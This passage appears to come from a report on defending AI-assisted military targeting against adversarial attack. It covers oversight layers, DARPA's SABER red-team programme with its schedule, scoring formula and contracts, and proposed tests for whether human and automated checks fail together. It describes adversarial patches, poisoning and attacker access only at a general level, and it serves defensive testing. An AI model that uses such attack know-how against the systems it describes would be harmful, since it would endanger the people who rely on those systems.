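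Several of these measures are parts of a secure channel, so encryption and network monitoring can protect the analyst's login, the information he reads and the order he sends, as well as the drone's video. This is a good reason to combine the two defences, even where the channel cannot detect a decoy or a false label.

Training has to cover pressure from inside the organisation as well as from the enemy. Ditz and colleagues recommend practical exercises, including role play, and secure channels for staff to report wrongdoing. In a targeting cell, an analyst might use such a channel if a superior told him to approve records he had not checked. The channel should lead to someone outside the chain of command that is pressing for faster approvals.

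The measures protect computers and credentials better than they protect human attention. Ditz and colleagues recognise that fatigue can undermine self-control and that poor working conditions can weaken motivation, but none of their six measures limits shifts or workload, so a force would have to add such limits itself. They based the list on analysis rather than experiments, call it a minimum, and leave later research to test how well the measures work.

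They also identify a problem that security software cannot solve. In their worked example, doctors use an AI system to help diagnose eye disease from scans and are also responsible for overseeing it, so reporting one of its errors may reveal that a doctor accepted the error. In the drone case, an analyst who approved a bad nomination is in the same position. They recommend having several layers of oversight and dividing power between different parties. For example, a team outside the targeting cell could review a random sample of approved and rejected nominations. That team would need the original images and its own sources, or it would merely repeat the analyst's work.

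### DARPA's operational tests

A force can check parts of this design in a laboratory, but DARPA doubts that laboratory results show how an attack would go in the field. Its SABER programme aims to build a model red team for the US military, with tools and procedures later teams could reuse. The military has an established process for testing ordinary cybersecurity in realistic conditions. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a set of slides for possible bidders, says the military had no equivalent for AI, no suitable testing ground and no guidelines for certifying AI red teams.

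DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's official call for proposals, starts from the premise that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. It notes that researchers often give themselves the complete model and full control of its inputs, so they skip the work of obtaining the model and getting an altered input in front of it. They also tend to test single pictures, whereas on a battlefield the camera and the target move, and the light, weather and viewing angle change. DARPA concludes that published results set an upper bound on what attacks can do, and that nobody knows how close a real attacker would come to it.

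The patches that failed in the Californian desert support this caution. However, the upper bound comes mostly from attacks that researchers tried one at a time, and a combination might do more damage than any of its parts did in the laboratory. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Bastian says researchers have not fully explored how an adversary could combine methods to cause real harm. The premise is therefore a reason to run realistic tests, but it does not show that fielded systems are safe.

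SABER is due to last 24 months. The first four are for preparation and the last two for writing up, with two nine-month exercises in between.

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Driverless ground vehicle | Helicopter-style drone |
| Task | Drive to a goal across country | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Likely sensors | Optical and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light | Optical and thermal cameras |
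| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions that succeed |
| Programme months | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to provide a baseline. Later experiments add tools the contractors have developed. According to the call, the team gets no passwords or model weights beforehand and has to obtain any access it needs.

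DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the experiments will vary how much the attackers know, from complete knowledge of the model to almost none. If attackers with little knowledge do much worse, the results would help show how much protection a force gains by keeping its model secret on a closed network.

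DARPA scores the red team with one formula:

effectiveness = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The three θ weights add up to 1. The goal is to raise the score by 10%, 20% and 40% over the baseline in the second, third and fourth experiments.

A higher score does not always mean that the attack did more harm. Suppose the three weights are equal and the baseline values are 0.8 for P, 0.6 for T and 0.7 for C, which gives a score of about 1.43. If the team halves T to 0.3 and cuts C to 0.4, the score rises by 40% to 2.0, although the vehicle still keeps 80% of its normal speed. Cheap, quick attacks matter in war, but a commander would need to see P separately from the combined score.

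### Awards and results so far

DARPA has announced at least three SABER contracts. BAE Systems received $3.9 million, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports $4.7 million for Lockheed Martin. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a $4 million contract in May. The three contracts total about $12.6 million. Kitware leads the development of physical attack techniques, will take part in field tests, and has the autonomy company Scientific Systems on its team.

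BAE's two-year contract began on 1 February 2026, according to HigherGov (2026), a database of government contracts. If the programme's schedule started on the same day, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. Some may never become public, because much of the work is classified and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish.

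Military units may adopt the test vehicle's software before the red team has finished looking for weaknesses. The ground vehicle may be RACER, from the DARPA project that later produced the Fort Knox demonstration. A bidder called it RACER in the questions and answers, and DARPA did not correct him. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that DARPA declared RACER ready for military use in January 2026, before the SABER contracts began.

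SABER covers only part of what a force needs to know. It excludes generative AI, so it will not test language-model assistants. Its purpose is to find weaknesses rather than develop defences, although the red team will share feedback with the people who built the systems. SABER could show that a drone is vulnerable without showing whether a second sensor or a better-trained operator would have saved the mission.

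### Testing the whole team

SABER's tests may include people to some extent. When asked whether the test systems would be fully autonomous, DARPA replied that the score would depend partly on degrading "decisions made by a human on-the-loop". But the main measures it has published, average speed and mission success, would not show whether the human noticed the attack or could have stopped it.

Military exercises with AI tend to highlight speed. During African Lion 2026, an exercise in Morocco, an American officer told CBS News (2026) that his team had made a decision in three minutes that might have taken two or three hours five years earlier. A person approved the target at the end. The CBS report does not cover how much of the three minutes that person had, or whether they would have caught a bad target nomination.

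A test of the whole team would use the force's own analysts, software, networks and procedures, with a red team trying to cause wrong decisions. It would not need live weapons, because the decision is the result that matters. The test should record at least the following.

| What to measure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Wrong vehicles approved and real targets missed | Whether the combined defence works |
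| Attacks that got past each check, and past each pair of checks | Whether the checks fail together |
| How long each reviewer spent, and which sources he opened | Whether the review could have found the error |
| Time until someone suspected an attack | Whether the team could warn other units |
| Time between an order to stop and the system stopping | Whether the supervisor had real power to intervene |
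| Correct nominations rejected after the attack | Whether the team lost trust in a useful tool |

Some test days should have no attack, so that the team cannot succeed by treating everything as hostile. Other cases should test the two risks that can arise without an enemy, such as vehicles in snow that the detector has never seen, or a real military truck outside a building that has become a clinic. The red team should know about the defences and have time between rounds to adapt to them.

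To find out what each of the six steps contributes, a force could test the full design, then repeat the test with each step removed in turn. This means testing seven arrangements, compared with 64 for every possible combination. If removing a step makes no difference, another step may already do the same job, or the test may not have included an attack that the removed step was needed to stop.

The most direct test of whether two checks fail independently is to count the attacks that both miss. Suppose the red team makes 200 attacks, and the detector and the analyst each miss 20. If their misses were unrelated, about 2 attacks would get past both. If both missed the same 11 attacks, they would almost certainly share a weakness, and the force should look for it before buying another check.

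Showing that only 0.1% of attacks get through would take about 3,000 attacks without a failure, which is more than any realistic exercise could include. But a modest test could detect the much higher rate of 5.1%. At that rate, the chance of at least one attack in 100 getting through would be about 99%, compared with about 10% if the true rate were 0.1%. These figures apply only if the attacks differ from one another, so showing the same printed patch to the same camera 100 times would count as one attack.
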